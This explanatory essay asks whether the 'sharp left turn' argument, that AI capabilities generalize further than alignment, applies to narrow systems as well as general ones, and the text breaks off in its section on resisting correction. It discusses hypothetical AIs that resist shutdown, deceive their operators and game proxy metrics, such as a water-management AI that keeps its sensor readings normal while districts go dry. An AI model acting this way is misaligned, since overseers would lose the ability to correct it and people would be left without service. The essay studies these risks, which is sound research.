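# Does the sharp left turn argument apply only to general reasoners, or also to narrow AI systems?

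## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an AI system starts to work well in situations far from anything it met in training, while the good behaviour its developers saw in training fails to carry over. The underlying claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, named the event in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He considers it a problem that almost every plan for safe AI will have to deal with.

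### The terms

An example from a shoe shop can illustrate the vocabulary. A shop assistant in their first job sells shoes, and the owner pays them a commission on every pair the customer doesn't return.

A system's capabilities are what it can bring about when it tries. The assistant's capabilities include reading a customer's mood, explaining a product and closing a sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) ties the word to specific conditions, since a person or a system can do a thing well in some circumstances and badly in others.

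Alignment is the match between what a system tries to bring about and what its developers intended. The owner of the shop intended customers to leave with shoes that fit. The assistant may want that too, or may want only the commission. Alignment does not depend on skill, so a clumsy assistant who cares about the customers is still aligned with the owner. Here, a system "tries" to bring about an outcome if its behaviour keeps steering towards that outcome as circumstances vary, whether or not the system has anything like a wish.

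The training distribution is the range of situations covered in a system's training, and anything outside that range is out of distribution. The assistant's training distribution is a year of interactions with shoe customers. For most current AI systems, training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the system, each of which improves its score on a set of examples or tasks.

A system generalizes when it applies what it learned in training to situations it has not met. A shop assistant who moves to the extended warranty counter and sells well there from the first morning has generalized a capability.

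The assistant can fail in two ways at the new counter. They may be unable to sell warranties, which is a capability failure because the skill is lost in the new situation, whatever the goal. Or they may be very good at selling warranties to people who have no use for them. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for a goal other than the intended one. In the shoe shop, an assistant who wanted commission behaved like one who wanted comfortable customers, because customers returned shoes that pinched and the assistant lost the commission. Few people return a warranty, so the two assistants behave differently at the new counter. An assistant who cannot sell does little damage and the owner soon notices, but one who sells well for the wrong goal does more damage the more skilled they are.

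### Soares's scenario

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the entire world almost single-handedly. It would not need to be trained for its most impressive feats. Soares compares this with the Moon landing, which people achieved with brains that had evolved for other purposes, without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that as the system's capabilities generalized, its alignment would prove shallow.

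He illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its AI in many video games and simulated worlds and finds that the AI readily pursues objectives described in English. It trains the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being switched off, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. The AI also learns to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply outside the training distribution, and only some of what it learned in training carries over. It still doesn't convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, an error OpenMind had trained out of it. But it stops accepting shutdown, and begins to avoid it and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

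One of the two lessons is about how to see the world accurately, which helps with almost anything the AI might be trying to do, while the other is about what it should be trying to do. Soares adds that all of this could happen without the AI redesigning itself, though that is one possible route. Humans became far more capable than other animals without any control over the design of their own brains.

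### The free parameter

Soares explains the asymmetry with the image of an attractor well, a basin into which a ball rolls from many different starting points. In his account, many kinds of training lead to the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. In arithmetic, for example, the same few rules apply to apples, coins and sheep, so practice with any of them teaches the same rules. But the well has what Soares calls a "free parameter", which is what the system uses its good thinking for, and no comparable well draws that parameter towards the developers' intended goal.

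A trained system can be described as a pair (*m*, *g*), where *m* is its method of working out facts and choosing effective actions, and *g* is the goal to which it applies that method. Training scores only the actions the system takes in training situations. A worse *m* lowers the score under nearly any *g*, so training consistently favors a better *m*. But if two goals, *g*₁ and *g*₂, call for the same actions in every training situation, then (*m*, *g*₁) and (*m*, *g*₂) earn the same score, and the score doesn't favor either goal. The difference appears only outside the training distribution, in situations where the two goals call for different actions.

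Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, made the same argument that month in terms of feedback: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A wrong goal gets no such correction if it leads to the right behaviour on the training cases.

The score doesn't determine which goal a system learns, but training might still favour the intended goal for another reason, such as a tendency to find simple solutions. Soares is also pessimistic because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running. A system that becomes better at pursuing goals therefore also becomes better at finding reasons to avoid shutdown. Training it to accept shutdown adds a habit that works against this competence. Soares expects the habit to disappear as the system becomes more competent, much as a child's habitual mistakes in addition disappear once the child understands arithmetic.

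It is hard to judge how much weight this deserves from the post alone, since Soares says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". He also does not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he expects little further warning before the event.

### The comparison with human evolution

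Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Our ancestors could not reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it was pleasant, and in their environment those drives served fitness well. Modern humans can reason about fitness, but they have not adopted it as a goal, and they have invented contraception. Human capabilities carried over to a world of laboratories and spacecraft, but the close fit between human behaviour and reproductive success did not.

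The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution offers no evidence about AI. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed that bottleneck. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic change, so people's abilities grew rapidly once they could pass on their knowledge. AI developers never had this bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power directly into training one large model. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI's abilities, or a similar divergence between its goals and its training.

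Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but rejects Pope's conclusion. He replies that Pope's account of culture covers only how ideas are produced and transmitted. Progress also requires people to select the ideas that hold up and to keep building on them without limit. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn new mathematics without any new data. An AI that could do all of this in every field would move far beyond existing knowledge and discover options that nobody had considered when they trained it. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the system itself produces unfamiliar situations in which its goals have not been tested.

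He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who deliberately builds the first humans and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a capacity to learn and a sensible set of drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, hormonal birth control and people playing video games. The drives still work as she designed them, but the humans have changed the world in which those drives led to high genetic fitness.

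Pope's objection doesn't apply to this story, because Ev is an engineer with a purpose and the story doesn't depend on a bottleneck between generations. Its weak point is that Ev is away for 100,000 years. Byrnes grants that developers who watch and correct their systems as they run are in a much better position than Ev, although he doubts that people can keep up with an AI that learns by itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, also replaces natural selection with deliberate choice, comparing training to a breeder picking the animals that show a desired trait.

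### The opposite claim

Some researchers hold that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and Beren Millidge, and illustrates it with someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it, so an AI that has learned human preferences has guidance about actions well beyond its own abilities. In the notation above, developers could fix *g* across a wide range of situations before *m* becomes good enough to reach them.

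The two camps disagree mainly about what motivations an AI acquires in training. If an AI is robustly motivated to do what people want, that motivation can guide it in new situations. Soares worries that the AI has something that only looks like that motivation in the situations developers have checked. An AI's understanding of what people want does not settle the disagreement, because the AI could predict their wishes perfectly and still aim at something else.

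OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a recent experiment that is relevant to part of this claim. Researchers trained a language model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The choice of documents affected the model's alignment on tests close to the training material, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar to that material. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted or acted as an agent, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The result concerns one method of alignment training in one model, and it does not show that capabilities generalized further at the same time, which is the other half of Soares's claim.

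### Three readings of the argument

Every system in these examples is a general reasoner, which can work out how to act in many unrelated domains, including ones it was not trained on. Soares's AI masters three sciences, and humans went from foraging to spaceflight. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on LessWrong, defines the term as a scenario in which capabilities "generalize across many domains". But the free-parameter explanation involves only a method, a goal and a training process that leaves the goal open. A narrow system, which is competent in only one domain, however skilled it is there, may have all of these. For example, a chess program's score in training also depends only on what it does in the games it plays.

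The argument can therefore be read in at least three ways. The labels for them are this reference's own, and an imaginary case shows how they differ. Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply better than any team of engineers but can do nothing else. Its developers intended every household to have clean water, and in training, readings from sensors in the pipes reliably showed whether households had it.

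On the strict reading, capabilities generalize further than alignment only in general reasoners. If a drought or a burst main puts a narrow AI that manages a water system in conditions far outside its training, its capabilities fail along with its alignment. Engineers see that it no longer works and replace it.

On the harm-only reading, capabilities can generalize further than alignment in any trained agent, but only a general reasoner can cause a catastrophe as a result. The water system might respond to the drought with great skill, and use it to keep the sensor readings high while some districts go dry. It would then be misaligned in exactly the sense Soares describes. But it has learned nothing about persuasion, computer networks or the people who maintain it, so it cannot stop them from switching it off.

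On the unrestricted reading, a narrow system can have misaligned goals and cause a catastrophe by pursuing them. The water system could do this without outwitting anyone if it controls something a whole city depends on and does the damage before the engineers understand what is happening.

The strict and harm-only readings differ on whether a narrow system's skills can generalize far beyond its training, which researchers can test on existing systems. The harm-only and unrestricted readings differ on how much damage a system can do by acting in only one domain, which may depend as much on the domain as on the AI.

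## What makes an AI system narrow or general

The imaginary water system counts as narrow because it only runs a water supply. But it learned from records of rainfall, pipe pressures and the habits of a whole city's residents, and it opens and closes real valves. A chess program also does only one thing, but it learns from no such data and controls no valves. People call both systems narrow because the word covers several properties, and a system can be narrow in one and broad in another.

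### Breadth and depth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) drew a widely used distinction between depth and breadth in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The paper divides depth into levels. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

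A narrow AI system can be far more skilled than any human at what it does. Morris and colleagues rate three narrow systems as superhuman: the chess program Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. When they first published their rating scheme, no general system had reached even the "competent" level. Getting even better at chess doesn't by itself enable a system to do a second task.

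A narrow system also differs from a general model with a narrow job. Suppose a city council uses a language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text, only to answer questions about parking permits. The model can still discuss chemistry if somebody asks. Morris and colleagues hold that a system's rating should depend on what it could do, regardless of how people use it. They apply this inconsistently, since their chart lists language models as general systems but also as narrow ones for a few tasks, such as simple coding. Unused skills matter for the sharp left turn because the system may draw on them when its situation changes, so a general model with a narrow job counts as general here. Whether the job could make the model narrow over time is a separate question.

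### Five properties

The most familiar property is task range, the set of tasks a system does well. Morris and colleagues divide task range into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use a scale that runs from a single game, through a group of related tasks such as driving and navigation, to everything the human mind can do.

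Training range is the variety of the data a system learned from, and it can differ from the task range. A filter for abusive comments does one task, but its developers have to train it on comments about every subject that attracts abuse. Soares's fictional AI has a task range wider than its training range. It trains on games, simulated worlds and moral dilemmas, and its abilities then improve sharply far outside that training.

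A system also represents some part of the world, meaning that it keeps track of certain things internally and its behaviour depends on them. A chess engine keeps track of the pieces, but not the opponent's nerves, the computer it runs on or the person who can turn that computer off. A self-driving car also has a single job, but it has to predict what pedestrians will do.

Reach is what a system can act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, which people can usually reset, from physical ones, where the effects may be permanent. Between them are mediated environments, where a system affects the world only through people who act on its output. Their score, from 0 to 5, combines the type of environment with how much control the system has there. Complete control of a simulated environment and slight control of a physical one both score 3.

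The last property is whether a system pursues goals, meaning that it adjusts its actions to reach an outcome as circumstances change. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, responds to each of its opponent's moves and keeps playing for a win. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and then stops, regardless of what happens to the prediction.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four systems show that generality and reach can diverge. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, the same grade for generality, but they rated Claude higher on reach. They rated a Waymo self-driving car below both language models on generality. It ranked above both on reach because it is a heavy vehicle moving through traffic. They add that an underlying model's profile can change whenever someone gives it new tools.

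### Closed domains

A domain is closed if developers can simulate every situation in it and score every outcome exactly. Chess is closed because a few rules generate every legal position and determine who has won. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe AI systems that learned by trial and error to match or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. They call such problems closed because each has a single, precisely defined reward, whereas reality is open-ended and has many rewards that are hard to define. In their account, the methods that mastered these games did not carry over to open-ended problems.

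Formal mathematics is also nearly a closed domain. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so it can score a proof without human judgement. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human mathematics and then generated a hundred million more using such a checker. But the checker scores only the proof, so if somebody mistranslates a question into formal language, the prover may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

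Protein structure is only partly closed, because developers can check a predicted shape against a laboratory measurement for some proteins but have no exact answer for the rest. A driving system is narrow, but driving is open because no simulator contains everything that can happen on a road.

In a closed domain, developers can test a system in any situation they choose, but not in every possible one. Go has more possible games than the observable universe has atoms, so a Go program will encounter positions unlike any it trained on. Experiments are needed to find out how such programs behave in those positions.

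### Five systems compared

The table describes a typical system of each type. The persuader is a hypothetical system trained only to change people's minds.

| System | Task range | Training range | What it represents | Reach | Pursues goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go engine | One game | Positions from that game | The board and possible replies | Moves in the game | Yes, winning |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific task | Protein sequences and measured structures | Regularities in how proteins fold | Nothing directly; scientists act on its predictions | No |
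| Theorem prover with a proof checker | Formal proofs in many branches of mathematics | Formal statements and proofs, mostly its own | Mathematical objects and relations | Steps in a proof | Yes, a proof the checker accepts |
| Language-model agent used only for coding | Very many tasks, of which its users want one | Text on almost every subject, and code | People, institutions, computers and AI systems, including facts about itself | Files and programs, and networks if its tools allow | Yes, the task in its instructions |
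| System trained only to persuade | One task, on any subject | Conversations and people's reactions to them | People in detail, and whatever they argue about | People, and through them anything people can do | Yes, a change in belief or behaviour |

The chess engine is narrow in every column but still pursues a single goal, so a system doesn't need breadth to pursue a goal. The protein predictor is just as narrow and pursues no goal. It therefore has no *g* in the earlier notation, and it's hard to say what it would mean for it to have the wrong goal. It can still make wrong predictions, and people can still misuse correct ones.

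The theorem prover is harder to classify. It only proves theorems, but people can translate questions from physics, economics or computer security into mathematics, so this one skill can serve many fields. The prover is still narrow because it doesn't do the translating itself, and its training doesn't connect the symbols in a proof to real things such as bridges or banks. If developers connect it to a language model that turns ordinary questions into formal ones, the combined system is much broader than the prover alone. Anyone who calls the prover narrow therefore has to specify which components count as part of it.

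The coding agent is narrow only in the task it is assigned. It has the same training range and representation of the world as the general model it is built on. Software is also a partly open domain, because an agent can run tests on its code and get an exact result, but code that passes the tests may not do what the user needed.

The persuader is the hardest to classify. Its range of tasks is as narrow as the chess engine's, but to persuade a farmer to change crops and a judge to change a ruling, it would need to represent farming, law and the two people. Silver and Sutton write that achieving a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. The persuader's environment includes everything that people care about, while the chess engine's is only a board. Its developers could try to keep the persuader narrow by training it on one subject, such as persuading smokers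 to quit, but even that system would have to learn a lot about motives and excuses.

One possible remedy is a middle category. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column to the chart by Morris and colleagues, for systems that do a diverse set of tasks across several domains. This helps classify an AI with expert skill in, for example, medicine and law but not much else. It does little to help classify the persuader, because the new category still depends on the number of tasks a system does, and the persuader does only one.

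### Two challenges to the distinction

Two papers from 2026 argue that the problem with classifying AI systems as narrow or general is more fundamental than a few awkward cases. Both conflict with the approach of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework in which Google DeepMind researchers propose assessing AI against the full range of human cognition.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find no sharp break between narrow and general, because even simple systems achieve some goals in some environments and no system achieves every goal in all of them. Humans, for example, fail in the deep sea and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in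 their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that anyone can reduce generality to one number without arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 90 on language and 10 on planning, while system B scores 45 on each. A has the higher average, 50 to 45. But if we multiply each system's two scores and take the square root, which penalizes imbalance, B leads 45 to 30. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for measures that penalize imbalance, because an average lets a few strengths hide weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that this is also a choice of formula, and that another would be about as plausible.

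If they are right, we would have to ask which goals a particular system can achieve, in which environments, and whether that combination is enough for the sharp left turn argument to work. It would make little sense to ask whether the argument applies to "narrow systems" as a class. An AI's failure at an easy task, such as counting the objects in a picture, would also not show that it lacks the abilities that make Soares's scenario dangerous.

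Soares and Yudkowsky answer a related objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a brother and sister who are hard to rank because each is better at one thing. The difficulty mostly disappears if one of them is better at two thousand things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly grant that chess machines are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. So the distinction between narrow and general still holds for the chess engine and the coding agent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's criticism applies mainly to systems like the persuader.

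Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and call human generality an illusion. In their view, evolution fitted people to a small set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook the rest because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever. An ordinary computer can beat him easily, so they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

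Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of these and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Their reply is convincing about universal intelligence, but it doesn't affect Soares's argument much, because he compares humans with chimpanzees, and humans can handle problems that chimpanzees can't, such as spaceflight.

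Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with adaptability, which they measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialists to beat generalists at any given task, because a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates them, as AlphaFold does. But they want AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

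Adaptability would change the question more than strange intelligence does. Two water systems could have identical skills today, even though one would need a year of retraining by its developers before it could run an electricity grid and the other could learn the job in an afternoon from the manuals. Judged by their current tasks, the two are equally narrow, but they differ in adaptability, and only the fast learner resembles Soares's AI. Specialization therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because an AI that can master any task it turns to is a general reasoner even if it has mastered only one so far.

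### What generality means in the sharp left turn argument

Soares gives no formal definition of generality. In a footnote, he says he means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He also says that the important domains are those that let a system reshape the world. This threshold is well short of universal competence, so he doesn't need humans to be general in any absolute sense.

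Of the five properties, task range is closest to what Soares means by generality, if it includes tasks the system never trained on. Task range is then close to adaptability, and Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. A system doesn't need to have trained on a wide range of tasks, because Soares expects the most impressive feats to come without specific training. Pursuing a goal isn't enough to make a system general, because the chess engine, which is narrow, also does that.

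Representation and reach matter because of the domains he chooses. An AI that taught itself a thousand new board games would be very adaptable but still couldn't change anything outside them. The AI he describes masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and it deceives its operators, which requires representing them. He therefore appears to use "generality" to mean the ability to work out how to act well in unfamiliar domains, including some that give power over the physical world and over people. The chess engine, the protein predictor and the theorem prover lack that ability, and the coding agent has at least some of it. Whether the persuader has it depends on how much it must learn about the world to win its arguments.

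## Which steps of the argument need general reasoning

Soares sets his threshold for generality by what a system could do to the world. A narrow system below that threshold could satisfy some premises of his argument but not others, and the three readings differ on which ones.

### How the published versions describe the system

A Go program never reaches Soares's threshold, however far its abilities extend beyond its training. But the threshold only limits which systems are dangerous, and Soares does not claim in his post that less general systems keep the goals their developers intended.

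Yudkowsky gives two versions of the claim in adjacent items of one list. In one, capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far", and in the other, they do so "once they start to generalize at all". Suppose the AI that runs a city's water copes well with a summer slightly drier than any in its records. It has kept its skill in a new situation, so the "at all" version covers it, but the "far" version probably doesn't.

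His explanation covers fewer systems than "at all" suggests. He thinks complicated cognitive machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, and that this core is why general intelligence exists and not just many unrelated special-purpose solutions. He thinks alignment has no such core. The water system may be one of those special-purpose solutions, in which case his explanation doesn't apply and the system copes with the dry summer for some other reason.

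Other alignment researchers later split the scenario into three claims. First, the AI's capabilities generalize to many domains, including ones that nobody trained it for. Second, alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition. Third, humans can't intervene, because they either don't notice in time or can't fix the problem when they do. The first claim excludes chess programs by definition. The researchers require many domains because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so an AI that was good at it would have to transfer its skills from other training. That is a reason to think a takeover needs breadth, but not a reason to think that an AI with a single skill would have the right goal.

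*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty*, a forum post about the same claim, also describes systems that do serious science and engineering across many domains. It offers a similar reason, that science gives a system power whatever its goals are. These texts specify broad systems because of what such systems could do, and they barely discuss what goals a narrow system would end up with.

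### The six premises

Soares doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs six:

1. Training gives the system a reusable method, and not just a stock of responses to particular situations.
2. The method still works in situations far from training.
3. Training doesn't settle which goal the system uses the method for.
4. In the new situations, the system has options that serve its learned goal but not the intended one.
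5. The system resists its developers' attempts to correct it.
6. It does harm that nobody can undo.

### Learning a reusable method

Soares expects AI systems to learn a reusable method because many different training scenarios teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. This premise seems to require breadth. A comment exchange on *New roles on my team* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023), a post advertising AI safety jobs at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helps clarify how much.

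An independent alignment researcher argued there that every piece of real-world data carries information about the same arithmetic and physics, while nothing comparable points towards human values. Another participant restated the argument as saying that if developers train an AI on diverse tasks with human feedback, hoping for both general skills and robust alignment, then by default they get the skills and not the alignment. The participant added that the environments have to be diverse and challenging enough, because in simple ones systems just memorize answers or learn simple heuristics that don't transfer. The researcher accepted this as an accurate summary.

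Tasks can be diverse even if they all come from one subject. A system can memorize all 100 ways to add two one-digit numbers. But there are more than 10³⁹ ways to add two twenty-digit numbers, too many for any system to store, so a system that reliably gets them right must have learned something like carrying. A system has to learn a method when there are more different situations than it can memorize, and a single domain such as Go has more than enough.

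However, the method will only be as broad as the variety in the training that produced it. Chess records reflect the rules of chess and contain nothing about gravity or people. Training on them could produce an excellent method for chess, but has no obvious way to produce the all-purpose method in Soares's account. A narrow system can therefore have an *m*, but only one that works within its domain.

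Some researchers doubt that even powerful systems will have a method in this sense. Perfect reasoning takes more computation than any machine has, so practical systems may rely on shortcuts that mix the method and the goal inseparably. The notation (*m*, *g*) would then describe their internals poorly. The argument could still hold, because it requires only that a system's behaviour keep steering towards some outcome when circumstances change. The researcher in the Cotra thread also thought such systems would probably have no cleanly describable goal inside them.

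### Keeping the skill far from training

A narrow system has no skill in other domains, so it can satisfy this premise only in a weaker form, by keeping its skill in unfamiliar situations within its own domain. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates distance from training with a network that recognizes forks. New pictures of the same forks, from angles left out of training, hardly test the network. A new fork of a similar design is near the edge of what it has learned, and most evaluations of AI systems test about that far from training. A fork carved from ice or bent double would be much further from training but still within the network's domain.

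Skill may grow further from its starting point in a closed domain than anywhere else. Byrnes points out that the chess version of AlphaZero keeps improving the longer it trains, with no new data from people, because its built-in chess simulator and checkmate detector show without error which ideas worked. A proof checker does the same for mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such check, so people have to rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together that improves with practice. Byrnes thinks a cycle of producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them drives the sharp left turn. This cycle can already run inside a closed domain, but for him the turn comes when an AI can run it in any domain.

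The cycle also changes the situations a narrow system encounters. As a chess program improves, it reaches positions that its weaker versions would never have reached, so it generates its own distribution shift. But it can still only choose among legal chess moves. Humans went through the same cycle and created options that did not exist when it began, such as ice cream and contraception.

Evidence that skill stops at the edge of the training domain doesn't count against this weaker premise. Byrnes relays a report that early reasoning models, trained on problems with known answers, got better at science and mathematics problems they had not seen but slightly worse at things like poetry. A defender of the strict reading would have to show that narrow skills fail even inside their own domain as soon as conditions become unfamiliar. That may be true of a system that learned only heuristics, but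 finding out how common it is requires experiments.

Some versions of the scenario add that skills in different domains improve together, or that they improve in a sudden jump. One suggested cause of a jump is that an AI slowly gets better at many things while it lacks one ability that would make all of them more effective, such as an understanding of its own situation, and then acquires that ability. A narrow system has fewer skills that such an ability could improve, so its developers have a better chance of seeing the intermediate stages. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump, though. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, but fears that people will waste the extra time.

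### The goal that training leaves open

This premise doesn't depend on how many domains a system is trained in. If two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, the score can't distinguish them. The premise does require a system that pursues a goal, so it doesn't apply to a protein-structure predictor. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes developers' task as making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, because they can check its behaviour in only some situations.

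In a closed domain, developers can check a system's behavior in a great many of the situations it could face. A chess program that prioritized capturing pieces over checkmate would lose games, and training would correct the fault. Yudkowsky's contrast between wrong beliefs, which reality corrects, and wrong goals, which it doesn't, is much weaker here because the wrong goal also loses games. A wrong goal can survive training only if it affects play solely in positions that training never reaches. Systems that manage a water supply or drive on a road have no such protection, because nobody can list everything that might happen there.

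Beren Millidge (2024) makes the fullest case against the premise in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. It starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that a reward model, the part that scores outputs, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger language model, and it works well even though developers put little effort into it. Checking a proof is generally far easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are good at getting it.

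Millidge adds that a judge that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine, whereas a system that has to steer an uncertain world towards one particular result must handle its uncertainty in just the right way. A model that learns from human writing also gains an understanding of values with little extra effort, because people discuss their values constantly. Experimental evidence also supports the idea that good behaviour can spread. Researchers rewarded a language model for behaving well in one domain, health, and found less deception and less gaming of its rewards in tests unrelated to health.

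However, most of Millidge's evidence is about judging, while the premise is about what a system pursues. Millidge admits not fully understanding how to instil values in the part of a system that acts on trained responses rather than explicit plans. Millidge also accepts that a system optimizing directly against a reward model may find the model's mistakes, especially if the system is much more powerful than its judge. Even a judge that is right almost every time may not be good enough, because a strong search for high scores will lead toward the cases the judge gets wrong.

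*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that training environments are always full of errors their designers don't know about, and that these errors distort a system's goals. Almost any environment, even with its errors, still rewards a system for being smarter. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data still learns something. But if human raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere system scores worse than an agreeable one. In the simple version of the argument, the intended goal *g*₁ and the wrong goal *g*₂ earn the same score, so training might produce the intended goal by chance. Here (*m*, *g*₂) earns more than (*m*, *g*₁), so training selects the wrong goal.

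The essay also argues that a capable system repairs its skills but not its values. Suppose a model has picked up the habit of guessing that the answer to any logarithm problem starts with a 2. If its calculations for a suspension bridge make no sense, it can trace the error to this habit and drop it. Now suppose it has learned to seem nice and also to make people dependent on it. It might notice that it wants people to be dependent, but no failed calculation gives it a reason to stop wanting that. Whether it tries to change depends on what else it wants.

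Both sides have general systems in mind, and both arguments are weaker for narrow ones. Millidge's optimism relies on the model being trained on human writing, which the water system was not. If the only trace of households in its data is a row of sensor readings, it can't represent the difference between "every household has water" and "every sensor reads normal", so nothing inside it corresponds to the goal its developers intended. The Goodfire essay relies on environments too complicated for their designers to understand, but the rules of chess are simple enough to understand. The premise is therefore weakest for narrow systems in closed domains and strong for narrow systems in open ones. It may even apply more strongly to the water system than to a language model, which at least has a concept of what people want.

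### New options that separate the goals

As a system becomes more skilled, two goals that led to the same actions in training can start to favor different ones, even if the system stays in the same domain. Suppose the water system learned to keep its sensor readings normal. Suppose also that in training it could find only the first two responses to a leak in this table, and that it later discovers a third.

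| Response to the leak | Sensors that read normal | Households with water |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the valves alone | 60% | 60% |
| Route water around the leak | 90% | 90% |
| Send most of the water through the pipes that have sensors | 99% | 50% |

During training, a system that aims for normal readings and one that aims to supply every household with water would both route water around a leak. Once a new response is available that restores normal readings but leaves half the city without water, the first system would use it. The leak is familiar, and only the system's ability to find responses has changed. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in simple game-playing agents.

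The alignment researcher in the Cotra thread considered the ability to work across domains much more important. In the researcher's view, the leading systems of 2023 pursued outcomes only within limited domains and could not chain together actions as different as dealing with people, writing programs and maintaining the computers they ran on. Training such a system to behave well in isolated domains gives it rough substitutes for the intended values, and these stop working once the system starts to combine domains.

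The leak shows that the goals can separate without combining domains, but combining them makes separation far more likely. A system with ten options in each of five unconnected domains has fifty options in total. If it can build plans that use one option from each domain, it has 100,000 (10⁵) possible plans. Each plan is another case where the two goals could conflict, and developers can't test them all.

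The caution Millidge describes, treating unfamiliar options as bad, would rule out the trick with the sensors only if the system recognized it as unfamiliar. It might not, because the trick uses ordinary valves in an ordinary way. A simpler remedy for a narrow system is to forbid it to let the flow to any district fall below a minimum, which developers can do because it controls only a few kinds of equipment. Somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, but it is easier to anticipate what a system might do with valves than everything a general reasoner might do.

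### Resisting correction

Soares expects AI systems to resist being stopped because, he argues, almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running. This reasoning applies to narrow goals as well as broad ones. But to act on it, a system has to represent that it can be stopped and have an action available that makes this less likely. A chess engine meets neither condition, because it represents only chess positions and can only choose moves. Deceiving operators requires more, including some model of what they believe and what would change their minds.

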